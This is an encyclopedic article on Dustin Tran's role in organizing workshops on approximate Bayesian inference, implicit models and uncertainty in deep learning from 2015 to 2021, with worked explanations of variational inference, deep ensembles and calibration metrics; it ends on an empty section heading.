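# Dustin Tran's workshops on approximate inference and uncertainty in deep learning

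## Dustin Tran, the workshops and the ideas they shared

Dustin Tran is a machine learning researcher known for work on probabilistic models, the reliability of neural networks and, more recently, large language models. As a doctoral student, Tran helped organize five research workshops between 2015 and 2018. Three were on approximate Bayesian inference, one on implicit models and one on uncertainty in deep learning. All five dealt with probability in models too complicated for exact calculation. From 2019 to 2021, other researchers ran another series of workshops, on uncertainty and robustness, and Tran gave an invited talk at the last one.

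Tran began a doctorate in statistics at Harvard and then transferred to computer science at Columbia University, under David Blei and Andrew Gelman. The new programme had the fewest logistical constraints and so left the most time for research, according to Columbia University's *Dustin Tran selected for Google PhD Fellowship* (2017). Tran's field there was Bayesian deep learning, which puts neural networks inside a statistical model so that researchers can estimate the uncertainty in the networks' parameters along with the predictions. Few people combined statistics and deep learning in 2017. Statisticians liked small models they fully understood, while deep learning had advanced through heuristics and scale.

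Wider use required software, and Tran led the development of Edward, a Python library for probabilistic programming. The user writes a model as a program that draws random quantities, and the library supplies the algorithms that fit it to data. In *Edward*, Tran, Kucukelbir and colleagues (2016) based the design on the statistician George Box's cycle of building a model, drawing inferences from data, criticizing the fit and starting again. They built it on TensorFlow, Google's library for neural networks, so that it could use graphics processors. Tran's Columbia thesis, *Probabilistic Programming for Deep Learning* (2020), reports that a successor, Edward2, ran the steps of a standard sampling algorithm 37 times faster than the rival package PyMC3. Edward2 ran on a graphics processor in that test while PyMC3 ran on an ordinary processor, so some of the speedup came from the hardware.

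The thesis also has a chapter on implicit models and one on variational inference, which was then one of the two main methods of approximate inference (the other was Monte Carlo sampling). So Tran was publishing on at least two of the three workshop subjects at the time.

By 2018 Tran was working at Google while studying at Columbia, and later became a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, working on the Gemini language models. Tran then moved to xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, and writes on a personal website of having led the post-training team there. Post-training takes a model already trained on a large body of text and shapes how it behaves. The site lists both Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 Fast among Tran's 2025 publications, so the move came in or near that year. Columbia University's *Current Students & Postdocs*, from Blei's laboratory, also lists xAI as Tran's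 employer.

### What workshop organizers do

Large machine learning conferences set aside a day or two for workshops, smaller meetings on a single theme. Anyone can propose one. For its 2017 workshops, the International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML (2017), asked for a title, an abstract, a timetable, a list of proposed speakers and short biographies of the organizers. Its workshop chairs chose among the proposals. The organizers controlled the format, style and content, invited the experts, moderated on the day and maintained a website. The conference handled registration and warned organizers not to expect money for travel.

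An organizer's influence comes before the meeting, in defining the topic and choosing who gets half an hour to speak. Organizers also choose among the submitted papers, but these carry less weight than conference papers. The 2015 approximate inference workshop took extended abstracts of two to four pages and posted the final versions on its site. For the 2017 ICML workshop on implicit models, authors had until 30 June to submit four pages and heard back on 14 July. They could submit work that was under review elsewhere or recently published in a journal or at a conference.

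This is deliberate, because workshops are for work in progress, and if a four-page version counted as formal publication, its authors might find it harder to publish the full paper later. The approximate inference series became more formal over time. By its second year as a separate symposium, each submission had at least three reviewers, who no longer saw the authors' names. Even then, Bui (2019), in *2nd Symposium on Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*, promised only the top-rated papers an invitation to appear in a volume of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, and the rest were for presentation only.

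### The meetings and Tran's part in them

The three approximate inference workshops took place at NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (now NeurIPS), under the name Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference, or AABI. Tran had a precedent in a 2014 workshop on variational inference. In the 2015 call for papers, *NIPS 2015 Workshop on Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mohamed (2015) listed nine organizers, with Tran first. The order is not alphabetical, so first place may reflect a larger share of the work, though this is weak evidence on its own. In January 2017, Tran's personal account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, held the workshop's web pages, which suggests that Tran looked after the website for at least part of the period.

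Broderick, Mandt and six colleagues organized the 2016 workshop (*Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*), and five people organized the next year's (NIPS, *AABI2017*, 2017). Only Tran, Stephan Mandt and James McInerney were organizers in all three years. All three had worked in Blei's group at Columbia, and Blei was an organizer twice and an adviser the third time. AABI in these years seems to have been at least as much a project of Blei's group and its friends as of any one student.

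Tran's fifth workshop was Uncertainty in Deep Learning, at the 2018 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. UAI (2018) lists four organizers, the smallest team of the five workshops.

The published organizer lists for the ICML workshops that followed in 2019, 2020 and 2021 do not include Tran, although the workshops had almost the same name as the 2018 one. ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2019) lists five other people. *ICML 2020 Workshop on Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (Lakshminarayanan, 2020) lists four of the same five, with Jasper Snoek in place of Justin Gilmer. *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) adds Silvia Chiappa and Sebastian Nowozin. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, who had also worked with Tran on the implicit models workshop, was the only organizer who carried over from the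 2018 team.

| Date | Meeting and place | Organizers | Tran's role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2015 | AABI, NIPS, Montreal | Dustin Tran, Tamara Broderick, Shakir Mohamed, Alp Kucukelbir, Stephan Mandt, James McInerney, Matt Hoffman, David Blei, Neil Lawrence | Organizer | Mohamed |
| December 2016 | AABI, NIPS, Barcelona | David Blei, Tamara Broderick, Andrew Gelman, Michael I. Jordan, Stephan Mandt, James McInerney, Kevin Murphy, Dustin Tran | Organizer | Broderick and colleagues |
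| 10 August 2017 | Implicit Models, ICML, Sydney | David Blei, Ian Goodfellow, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Shakir Mohamed, Rajesh Ranganath, Dustin Tran | Organizer | ICML |
| 8 December 2017 | AABI, NIPS, Long Beach | Francisco Ruiz, Stephan Mandt, Cheng Zhang, James McInerney, Dustin Tran | Organizer | NIPS |
| 10 August 2018 | Uncertainty in Deep Learning, UAI, Monterey | Andrew Wilson, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dustin Tran, Matt Hoffman | Organizer | UAI |
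| June 2019 | Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning, ICML, Long Beach | Yixuan Li, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dan Hendrycks, Thomas Dietterich, Justin Gilmer | Not on the organizer list | ICML |
| 8 December 2019 | AABI symposium, Vancouver | Thang Bui, Adji Dieng, Dawen Liang, Francisco Ruiz, Cheng Zhang | Advisory committee | Bui |
| July 2020 | Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning, ICML, online | Yixuan Li, Dan Hendrycks, Jasper Snoek, Thomas Dietterich, Balaji Lakshminarayanan | Not on the organizer list | Lakshminarayanan |
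| 23 July 2021 | Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning, ICML, online | Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dan Hendrycks, Yixuan Li, Jasper Snoek, Silvia Chiappa, Sebastian Nowozin, Thomas Dietterich | Invited speaker | Lakshminarayanan and colleagues |

Tran's 2021 talk, "Uncertainty Modeling from 50M to 1B", immediately followed the opening remarks. The career summary and publication list on Tran's website don't mention these meetings or any later ones.

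### Posteriors and predictive averages

A neural network turns an input, such as a medical scan, into an output, such as a probability for each diagnosis. The output depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training looks for a single setting of the weights that fits the data, but many other settings may fit about as well and give different predictions for the next scan.

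A Bayesian keeps all the settings and asks how plausible each one is. Write θ for the weights and D for the data. The prior p(θ) says how plausible a setting was before anyone saw the data, and the likelihood p(D | θ) says how probable the data would be if that setting were right. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over the model's unknowns once the data are in. The denominator p(D) adds up likelihood times prior over every possible setting, so that the posterior probabilities sum to one. To predict an output y for a new input x, one lets every setting make its own prediction and averages them, giving each the weight that the posterior assigns to it:

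p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

A coin example shows how averaging over possible models can reduce overconfidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or loaded to land heads 80% of the time, and it comes up heads three times in a row. A fair coin does that 12.5% of the time and the loaded one 51.2%, so the posterior probability that the coin is loaded is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125), or about 80%. The chance of a fourth head is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 74%. Someone who considered only the likelier coin would overconfidently say 80%, and a network with a single setting of its weights can make the same mistake.

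With two coins, the sums have two terms. A network with a million weights, each limited to two possible values, has 2^1,000,000 settings, a number with more than 300,000 digits, and p(D) includes a term for each setting. Real weights vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral in a million dimensions. Some simple models have a short algebraic solution, but the stacked nonlinear functions of a neural network generally rule that out. The predictive average is no easier to compute, because it covers the same settings, depends on the posterior, and involves running the network again for each setting.

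Approximate inference estimates a posterior that cannot be computed exactly. Monte Carlo methods represent the posterior by random samples. They don't need to compute p(D), because it cancels in the ratio of posterior probabilities used to compare two settings. The most common kind, Markov chain Monte Carlo, reaches the right answer given unlimited time, but the organizers of the 2015 workshop complained in their NeurIPS abstract, *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*, that such methods are "often slow to run and difficult to evaluate in finite time". Variational inference picks the distribution closest to the posterior from a simple family. This replaces an integral with a search, which computers do quickly, but extra computing time will not remove the error if no distribution in the family has the right shape.

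Implicit models, such as epidemic simulators, can generate data, but a different term of Bayes' rule, the likelihood p(D | θ), can't be evaluated for them. Both of the usual methods for finding the posterior therefore have to be modified.

### Confidence, and when to trust it

Deep ensembles are a blunter way to get an average. One trains several networks separately, usually from different random starting points, and averages their predictions:

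p(y | x) ≈ (1/M) [p(y | x, θ₁) + … + p(y | x, θ_M)]

Suppose three networks put the probability that a scan shows a tumour at 97%, 95% and 96%. The ensemble's prediction is their average, 96%. On a more unusual scan, the networks might give 95%, 90% and 40%, which average to 75%. The first network's prediction alone would not have shown that uncertainty. The formula looks like the predictive average, but with M settings of the weights instead of all possible settings. These settings are the end points of M separate training runs, not samples from the posterior, so it is debatable whether a deep ensemble is approximate inference or only resembles it.

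Any method's probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Of all the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Calibration is different from accuracy. If two diseases are equally common, a model that gives each a 50% probability for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor tell them apart.

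A model that is well calibrated on one set of data can also be poorly calibrated on another. Researchers usually measure calibration on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, but a model in use may receive data from new hospitals, new cameras and new kinds of input. Any difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use is called distribution shift. The organizers of the 2019 workshop at ICML gave the extreme example of a network trained to read handwritten digits that assigns high confidence to its answer when given a picture of a cat.

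Averaging over the posterior should help here, because weight settings that make the same predictions for digits need not do so for cats, and differing predictions would lower the average's confidence. But this depends on how networks behave, and Bayes' rule does not guarantee it. If every plausible setting makes the same mistake about the cat, the average will too.

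## The approximate inference workshops, 2015 to 2017

### 2015: from variational to approximate inference

AABI began as a broader version of the 2014 workshop on variational inference. Google had helped organize that workshop because it wanted large probabilistic models that could cope with the many inconsistencies and gaps in the data that train services such as image search, according to Google Research's *Advances in Variational Inference* (2014).

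Much of the 2015 abstract repeats the 2014 one almost word for word. The 2014 organizers wrote, for the NeurIPS workshop *Advances in Variational Inference*, that variational methods had "clearly emerged as a preferred way" to make Bayesian inference tractable. A year later, Broderick and colleagues made the same claim for approximate inference in general. They also included other techniques, such as expectation propagation, which approximates the posterior one piece at a time, and the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the posterior's peak.

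In the call for papers, Mohamed asked participants to discuss how to characterize the trade-offs between a method's speed, its accuracy, the range of problems it suits and the complexity of the models it can learn. The choice between methods is easy at the extremes. In *Variational Inference*, Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) recommended Monte Carlo for a small data set that took 20 years to collect, because precision would justify the slower computation. They recommended variational inference for a model of a billion documents used to serve search results. They offered little theory for the cases in between and wrote that the relative accuracy of the two methods was still unknown.

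Variational inference dominated the day, although the call was wider. Six of the nine talks listed in NeurIPS's *NIPS 2015 Workshops* (2015) have "variational" in the title. The day also included a panel on "tricks of the trade" and ended with an hour-long panel on the foundations and future of the field.

### The evidence lower bound

To find the member q of its family that is closest to the posterior, variational inference usually minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise:

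KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[log q(θ)] − E_q[log p(θ | D)]

E_q means an average over settings θ drawn from q. The formula contains the posterior, which is the thing nobody can compute. But Bayes' rule says that log p(θ | D) = log p(D, θ) − log p(D), where p(D, θ) is the likelihood times the prior. Substituting this and rearranging gives

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

where ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D, θ)] − E_q[log q(θ)]

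The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The ELBO contains only quantities that a computer can evaluate or estimate. Statisticians call p(D) the evidence, and since the KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO can't exceed the log of the evidence. This is why its full name is the evidence lower bound.

For the coin that came up heads three times, with the two kinds of coin equally likely beforehand, p(D) is 0.3185 and its natural logarithm is −1.14. If q gives each kind of coin a probability of 50%, the ELBO is −1.37. If q gives the loaded coin 80%, close to the true posterior, the ELBO rises to −1.14 and the gap almost disappears.

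### How the approximation becomes overconfident

The mean-field family, the most common choice, treats the unknowns as independent. Suppose the true posterior for two unknowns is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with a variance of 1 for each and a correlation of 0.9. Knowing the second unknown would reduce the variance of the first to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The best mean-field approximation to the first unknown comes from averaging the logarithm of this narrower density over the possible values of the second. Averaging can shift the centre of the bell but doesn't change its width, so the approximation gives each unknown a variance of 0.19 instead of 1.

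The approximation shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.44. Someone who relied on it would report a 95% interval of ±0.85 around the mean, when the correct one is ±1.96. The reported interval would contain the unknown value only about 61% of the time.

Blei and colleagues trace the problem to the KL divergence, which penalizes q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, and less for missing places where the posterior has plenty. The posterior in the example is a long, thin ellipse. A round approximation wide enough to reach its ends would stick out at the sides, so the best one is small.

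The error depends on what one wants to predict. The approximation gives a variance of 0.38 for both the sum and the difference of the two unknowns. The true variance of the sum is 3.8, so the approximation is ten times too low, while the true variance of the difference is 0.2, so it is too high. Blei and colleagues say that variational inference generally underestimates variance but that this may be acceptable for some tasks, and they cite several studies in which this did not worsen its predictions.

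At the 2015 workshop, *Hierarchical Variational Models* (Ranganath, Tran and Blei, 2015) proposed putting a prior on the parameters of the approximation itself as one remedy. In the Gaussian example, both unknowns could share a random centre with a variance of 0.9, with separate noise of variance 0.1 added to each. Each unknown would then have a variance of 1 and their correlation would be 0.9, exactly as in the posterior. But the density of q is now an average over every possible centre, which is usually hard to compute, so the method maximizes a second, looser lower bound.

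The 31 accepted papers that Broderick and colleagues posted include other repairs. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan kept the mean-field fit but corrected its estimates of how the unknowns vary together. Programs usually maximize the ELBO using slopes estimated from random samples, and noise in those estimates slows the search. Weber and colleagues borrowed techniques from reinforcement learning to reduce the noise.

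These papers were part of a wider discussion about whether to improve posteriors with richer families or with a different objective. There was also a call for more theory. Software had made basic variational inference easy to use, and a researcher could implement it in about five lines of code with the statistical package Stan or the Python library autograd.

### 2016: software, applications and diffusion

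For the 2016 workshop, Broderick and colleagues kept the general theme and asked in particular for unconventional techniques, software tools and work on difficulties in applications. In his announcement, *NIPS 2016 Workshop on Approximate Inference* (2016), Tran emphasized "the practice of approximate inference", with theory and new methods as means to that end.

Tran was also on the software panel, representing Edward. NeurIPS's *Panel on Advances in Software for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2016) lists Edward beside Stan, Stanford's WebPPL, Harvard's BNPy and Google's TensorFlow. Tran was promoting Edward at a workshop that Tran had helped steer towards software, although rival packages were represented on the same panel. Tran was a natural choice in any case. Another 2016 workshop also had Tran on its software panel, and its *CALL FOR PAPERS* describes Tran as Edward's lead developer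 and a contributor to Stan.

Such libraries let a user write down almost any model, but fitting it is harder to automate. Jeffrey Ling, a researcher who heard Tran talk about Edward at a different workshop a year later, wrote in *NIPS 2017* that the main difficulty seemed to be the lack of a general inference procedure.

Two of the invited talks in 2016 dealt with very large data sets. Jeffrey Regier described a model of astronomical images in which the properties of each star and galaxy determine how many photons should reach each pixel. Variational inference then estimates those properties from the observed photons. Regier's team had scaled the method to 55 terabytes of images and as many as 16,384 processor cores. Jonathan Huggins proposed shrinking the data. Because large data sets are often redundant, Huggins selected a small subset, called a coreset, and weighted its members to represent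 the rest. In experiments, the size of the coreset needed did not depend on the size of the original data set. The method had a guarantee on its error, but Huggins argued that this was the wrong kind of guarantee for Bayesian inference and proposed another.

The first talk of the day had the most striking sequel. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist and neuroscientist, spoke on learning generative models by reversing diffusion. He had developed the idea with Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). Their method repeatedly adds a little random noise to a picture until almost nothing of it remains. If each step keeps 99% of the variance of the previous image and replaces the rest with noise, less than 1% of the original brightness pattern survives after 1,000 steps. A neural network then learns to undo each step. To make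 a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and works through all the steps in reverse.

Variational inference normally adjusts q while the model stays fixed, or learns the two together. The diffusion method is also variational inference, but its q is the noising process, which the designer can fix in advance, and training raises the evidence lower bound by improving the model. This is manageable because the network only has to reverse one small step at a time.

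Diffusion later became a leading way to generate images. The speaker in CBMM's *Diffusion and Score-Based Generative Models* cites the text-to-image systems DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion as products of this line of research. The paper had appeared in March 2015, 21 months before the talk, so the idea didn't originate at the workshop, but the organizers chose the talk to open the meeting years before those systems existed.

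### 2017: implicit models

The 57 papers that Broderick and colleagues posted for 2016 included "Wild Variational Approximations", by Yingzhen Li and Qiang Liu. A wild approximation is an implicit model used as the approximating distribution q. Liu spoke on the same subject at the ICML workshop on implicit models in August 2017.

Researchers in several fields had been working on such models, often separately. Ecologists simulate animal populations, biologists simulate family trees of species and physicists simulate collisions of particles. Their standard statistical method was approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which runs the simulator at many parameter settings and keeps those whose output resembles the real data. In machine learning, interest had grown rapidly with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces fake data and a second tries to distinguish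 it from real data. The organizers wanted to bring these groups together. In his announcement for ICML, Tran hoped to foster "discussion across communities" and listed topics ranging from ABC to adversarial training.

The ICML programme mixed the fields. Stefano Ermon spoke about using GANs to imitate an expert's behaviour, and Jun-Yan Zhu about translating images from one style to another without matched pairs of examples. Sanjeev Arora asked whether GANs learn the distribution of their training data. A GAN may produce convincing faces but leave out many kinds of face, and because it gives no density, one can't check how probable the missing ones are under the model. Dougal Sutherland proposed comparing generated samples directly with real data, using statistical tests of whether two sets come from the same distribution.

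A classifier can make that comparison too. Take equal numbers of samples from two distributions, p and q, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Let c(x) be the probability it gives that a sample x came from p. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier has

c(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], so c(x) / [1 − c(x)] = p(x) / q(x)

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that x came from p, then x is four times as probable under p as under q, and neither density has to be evaluated. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, list classification as one of four ways to compare densities and show how GANs fit into this older statistical problem. Both helped organize the ICML workshop.

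### Bayesian inference without a likelihood

In *Hierarchical Implicit Models and Likelihood-Free Variational Inference*, Tran, Ranganath and Blei (2017) used this trick to extend variational inference to simulators. The paper first appeared in February 2017, six months before the workshop, which all three authors helped organize.

Their models have parameters β that apply to all the data and hidden variables z_n that each belong to a single observation x_n. The ELBO contains the difference between log p(x_n, z_n | β) and log q(z_n | x_n, β), but the first term can't be computed for a simulator. Tran and colleagues also subtract the log probability of x_n in the observed data, which doesn't affect the choice of the best q. This turns the difference into the logarithm of a ratio between two joint distributions, both of which can be sampled. Running the simulator produces pairs of x and z from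 p, while picking a real observation and sampling z from the approximation produces pairs from q.

A neural network r learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart, and at its best its output equals the log ratio. The objective becomes

ELBO = E_q[log p(β) − log q(β)] + Σ_n E_q[r(x_n, z_n, β)] + constant

The algorithm improves the classifier and the approximation together, using small batches of data. It never evaluates the density of q for the hidden variables, so this part of the approximation can also be implicit and need not have a simple shape. Tran and colleagues made the algorithm available in Edward.

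They first tried it on a simulator of predators and prey, whose parameters control how fast the two populations grow and shrink. With a single simulated history, three versions of ABC all produced 95% intervals that contained the true parameters. But these versions needed 100,000 simulations, of which the simplest accepted only about four (0.004%). The new method gave narrower posteriors. It could also handle 100,000 histories at once, and its posterior then concentrated near the true value.

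Tran and colleagues count the narrower posteriors as a success. ABC tends to exaggerate uncertainty because it accepts simulations that only roughly match the data. However, this experiment used a mean-field approximation for β, the same family that shrank a variance of 1 to 0.19 in the Gaussian example, so some of the extra confidence may be false. Checking this would require repeating the experiment on many simulated histories and counting how often the intervals contain the true parameter values.

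The second experiment tested classification. The "Bayesian GAN" is a network with a prior over its weights that takes an input and random noise and outputs a label. Tran and colleagues compared it with an ordinary Bayesian neural network, which outputs probabilities for the labels. They fitted each model both by variational inference and by finding the single most probable setting of the weights. The table gives the error rates on test data.

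| Model | Fitting method | Crabs | Pima | Covertype | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian GAN | Variational | 3% | 23.2% | 15.4% | 1.36% |
| Bayesian GAN | Single setting | 12% | 24.0% | 18.5% | 2.83% |
| Bayesian neural network | Variational | 2% | 24.2% | 16.4% | 3.11% |
| Bayesian neural network | Single setting | 5% | 32.0% | 18.8% | 6.23% |

Variational inference was more accurate than a single setting of the weights in all eight comparisons, which is better evidence for averaging over weights than for the GAN. Of the two variational fits, the GAN was clearly more accurate on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, slightly more accurate on two other data sets, and less accurate on the fourth. The comparison covers only accuracy, not whether either model was less confident when it was likely to be wrong.

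In the last experiment, a network with noise in its hidden layers learned to write arithmetic expressions such as x + x * x after training on sequences of up to 15 symbols. Its output roughly followed the rules, apart from some repeated operators.

The method had two serious limits. The classifier takes the model's parameters as input, so the method can't handle a very large network without changes. Ratio estimation was also unstable, which Tran and colleagues called an open challenge. Trouble can arise when p and q barely overlap. A classifier probability of 99.9% implies a ratio of 999, and 99.99% implies 9,999, so a tiny error in the classifier can change the estimate tenfold.

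### AABI 2017 and the chicken

The third approximate inference workshop, in December 2017, had no special emphasis. NIPS invited work on any method of Bayesian inference and suggested applications from computational biology to recommender systems and privacy. In *NIPS 2017 Workshop on Approximate Inference* (2017), Tran highlighted the prize money, roughly $3,000, and a new best paper award. The workshop was larger than its predecessors. Broderick and colleagues posted a list of 67 papers, more than twice as many as in 2015.

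The main series now included implicit models, and Li (2017), in *Invited talk*, spoke on how to estimate gradients for them. The theory that participants had wanted in 2015 was also starting to appear. Yixin Wang presented work with Blei on the consistency of variational inference, meaning whether its answers settle on the right values as data accumulate. A later paper, *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019), proved that for a broad class of models the mean-field method's best single estimates lose essentially no accuracy when there are enough data, even though the method understates their uncertainty. Users who want only an estimate can therefore often accept the approximation, but they must correct it if they also need to know how far to trust that estimate.

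The day ended with another panel on foundations. NeurIPS's *Panel* (2017) lists Blei, Zoubin Ghahramani, Katherine Heller, Tim Salimans and Max Welling, with Matt Hoffman moderating. According to *NIPS 2017*, the panelists partly discussed whether deep learning had made older statistical models obsolete. Welling said he would not miss the exponential families, but Blei still found them useful for some discrete data. Exponential families are a class of distributions with convenient algebra that much of variational inference had relied on.

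Ghahramani raised the problem of distribution shift and said that researchers should test models on data that differs in kind from the training data. Ghahramani's example, a chicken shown to a classifier trained on MNIST, resembles the cat that the 2019 organizers would use. The chicken is not a digit, but the classifier has to divide its probability among the ten digits. It estimates how probable each digit is for a given picture, but not how probable the picture itself is.

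## The workshops on uncertainty and robustness, 2018 to 2021

### From uncertainty to robustness

Tran and three colleagues organized the workshop Uncertainty in Deep Learning at UAI 2018. Ghahramani, who had raised the problem of the chicken eight months earlier, was an invited speaker. The organizers wrote that an accurate network can still fail because it had too little training data, because it generalizes badly to unfamiliar inputs, or because the data are noisy. More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from having too little, which researchers call epistemic, but not the uncertainty that comes from noise, which they call aleatoric. Separating the two was one of the workshop's nine topics.

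UAI's *Workshops* (2018) gives the aim as "rigorous treatment of uncertainty in deep learning models". The organizers welcomed both Bayesian and classical approaches. Topics included calibration, distribution shift, deep Gaussian processes, and inference in generative models. They also included active learning, which uses uncertainty to choose which example to label next, and Bayesian optimization, which uses it to choose the next experiment. The first contributed talk in Uncertainty in Deep Learning's *Schedule* was on random sum-product networks, a type of model whose probabilities a computer can calculate exactly, without approximate inference.

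The ICML workshops still covered calibration and Bayesian networks but paid much more attention to inputs that can make a model fail. For ICML's *Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning* (2019), the organizers asked for work on corruptions such as blur, adversarial perturbations (small changes chosen to fool a model), security, and open-set recognition, where new classes appear after training. Two organizers, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, had just published a benchmark of common corruptions, so the new topics were partly due to the change in organizers. The list no longer included deep Gaussian processes, generative models, active learning or Bayesian optimization.

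In the 2020 *CALL FOR PAPERS*, Lakshminarayanan dropped security and added model misspecification and new data sets and protocols for testing models under distribution shift. The organizers now also wanted models to stay accurate when the time, place or hardware changed, which is harder than noticing the change. In 2021, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added causal mechanisms. A classifier that has learned the features of cows themselves should still recognize one on a beach, where a classifier that relies on the surrounding grass will fail.

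The submissions did not follow the calls closely. ICML's *Poster Session* for 2020 lists more than 120 posters, including several on active learning and approximate inference. Tran co-authored two of them.

I'd call the workshops from 2018 to 2021 one series, with a change of emphasis after the first year. The 2018 workshop took place at a different conference from the later ones, and Lakshminarayanan was the only organizer they shared. But a biography of Lakshminarayanan, published with the lecture *Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning* by Lakshminarayanan, Tran and Snoek, counts 2018, 2019 and 2020 as workshops on the same theme. The 2018 website also had "udl" in its address, and the organizers used the same abbreviation for ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)* in 2020 and *Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning* in 2021.

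### The tutorials and expected calibration error

Tran was not an organizer after 2018, but he taught the subject with two people who were, Lakshminarayanan and Jasper Snoek. Besides the lecture, they gave a two-and-a-half-hour tutorial, *Practical Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, at NeurIPS on 7 December 2020. In 2021 Tran also taught with Zachary Nado, a colleague at Google. Their *Reliable Deep Learning with Edward2 & Uncertainty Baselines* described their team's mission as developing models that "know what they don't know".

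The NeurIPS tutorial began with how to measure uncertainty. Expected calibration error sorts a model's predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 48 right, and makes 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Accuracy in the first bin is 80%, a gap of 0.15. The second bin has no gap. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

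The measured gap depends on the choice of bins. If the model had got 30 of the 40 less confident predictions right, the gap would be 0.15 in both bins, and so would the average. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, the average confidence would be 81% and the accuracy 78%, a gap of only 0.03, because underconfidence in one group offsets part of the overconfidence in the other.

Tran and colleagues warned that the measure can also favour an unhelpful model. If three of ten patients are ill, a model that gives every patient a 30% chance of illness has no calibration error. A second model that gives the three ill patients 90% and the seven healthy ones 10% is more useful, but has an error of 0.1. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, is 0.21 for the first model and 0.01 for the second (lower is better).

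Temperature scaling is a simple fix for overconfidence. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, a constant of about 2.1 would turn the 95% in the first example into the correct 80%. It would also turn the 60%, which was already correct, into 55%, so the calibration error would fall from 0.09 to about 0.02. The constant comes from a separate set of data and, according to the tutorial, may be wrong after a distribution shift.

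In their tutorial, Tran and colleagues recommended deep ensembles as consistently among the best methods, especially under distribution shift. They were less enthusiastic about Bayesian neural networks. They said that researchers often gave the prior less influence than Bayes' rule requires, which left it unclear what the model was, and that variational methods explored the area around one good setting of the weights but missed the others. They also rejected the habit of treating Bayesian averaging and ensembles as special cases of each other.

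### Tran's 2021 talk

Seven months later, at the ICML workshop, Tran's *Uncertainty Modeling from 50M to 1B* raised "one specific problem" with the field, which was scale. Many papers took a fixed network, added a method for estimating uncertainty and reported an improvement over the original, without counting the extra computation. An ensemble of ten networks uses ten times as much computation as one. Tran argued that the improvement would shrink a great deal or vanish if researchers compared the ensemble with a single network scaled up tenfold. He said they should instead plot the quality of uncertainty and robustness as a function of computation and try to improve the whole curve.

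The first part of the talk was about more efficient ensembles. In BatchEnsemble, the members share one weight matrix W, and each member has its own two short vectors, r and s. A member's weight in row i and column j is W_ij × r_i × s_j. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so ten separate networks need ten million. With ten members, BatchEnsemble needs the shared million plus 2,000 for each member, or 1.02 million in all.

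However, BatchEnsemble mostly saves memory. It copies each example once per member and produces an output for each copy, so ten members still do roughly ten times the computation of one. The charts Tran showed had the number of parameters on the horizontal axis, which makes BatchEnsemble look much better than it would if the axis were computation, as the abstract proposed.

Tran then turned to priors. Placing a prior on only the short vectors gives a Bayesian neural network that needs slightly more computing resources than BatchEnsemble. Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its data, acts as another kind of prior, but it combined badly with ensembles. Mixup, for example, blends two pictures and their labels, so a network might learn to output "70% cat, 30% dog". This makes each network less confident, and averaging their predictions lowers confidence again, so the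 ensemble becomes underconfident. One of Tran's two posters in 2020 addressed this problem. Tran reported that, with a correction, ensembles and augmentation together reached the best calibration then known on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The talk ended with results that Matthias Minderer and colleagues had obtained that year on much larger networks. Recent designs were not badly calibrated, contrary to what earlier papers had suggested. Within a family of models, larger ones were somewhat worse calibrated on familiar data but better calibrated on shifted data, and a model's accuracy predicted its calibration fairly well. If these results held, larger models would achieve part of what uncertainty researchers were working toward, and the researchers' methods had to improve on what scale alone provided.

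### Repulsive ensembles

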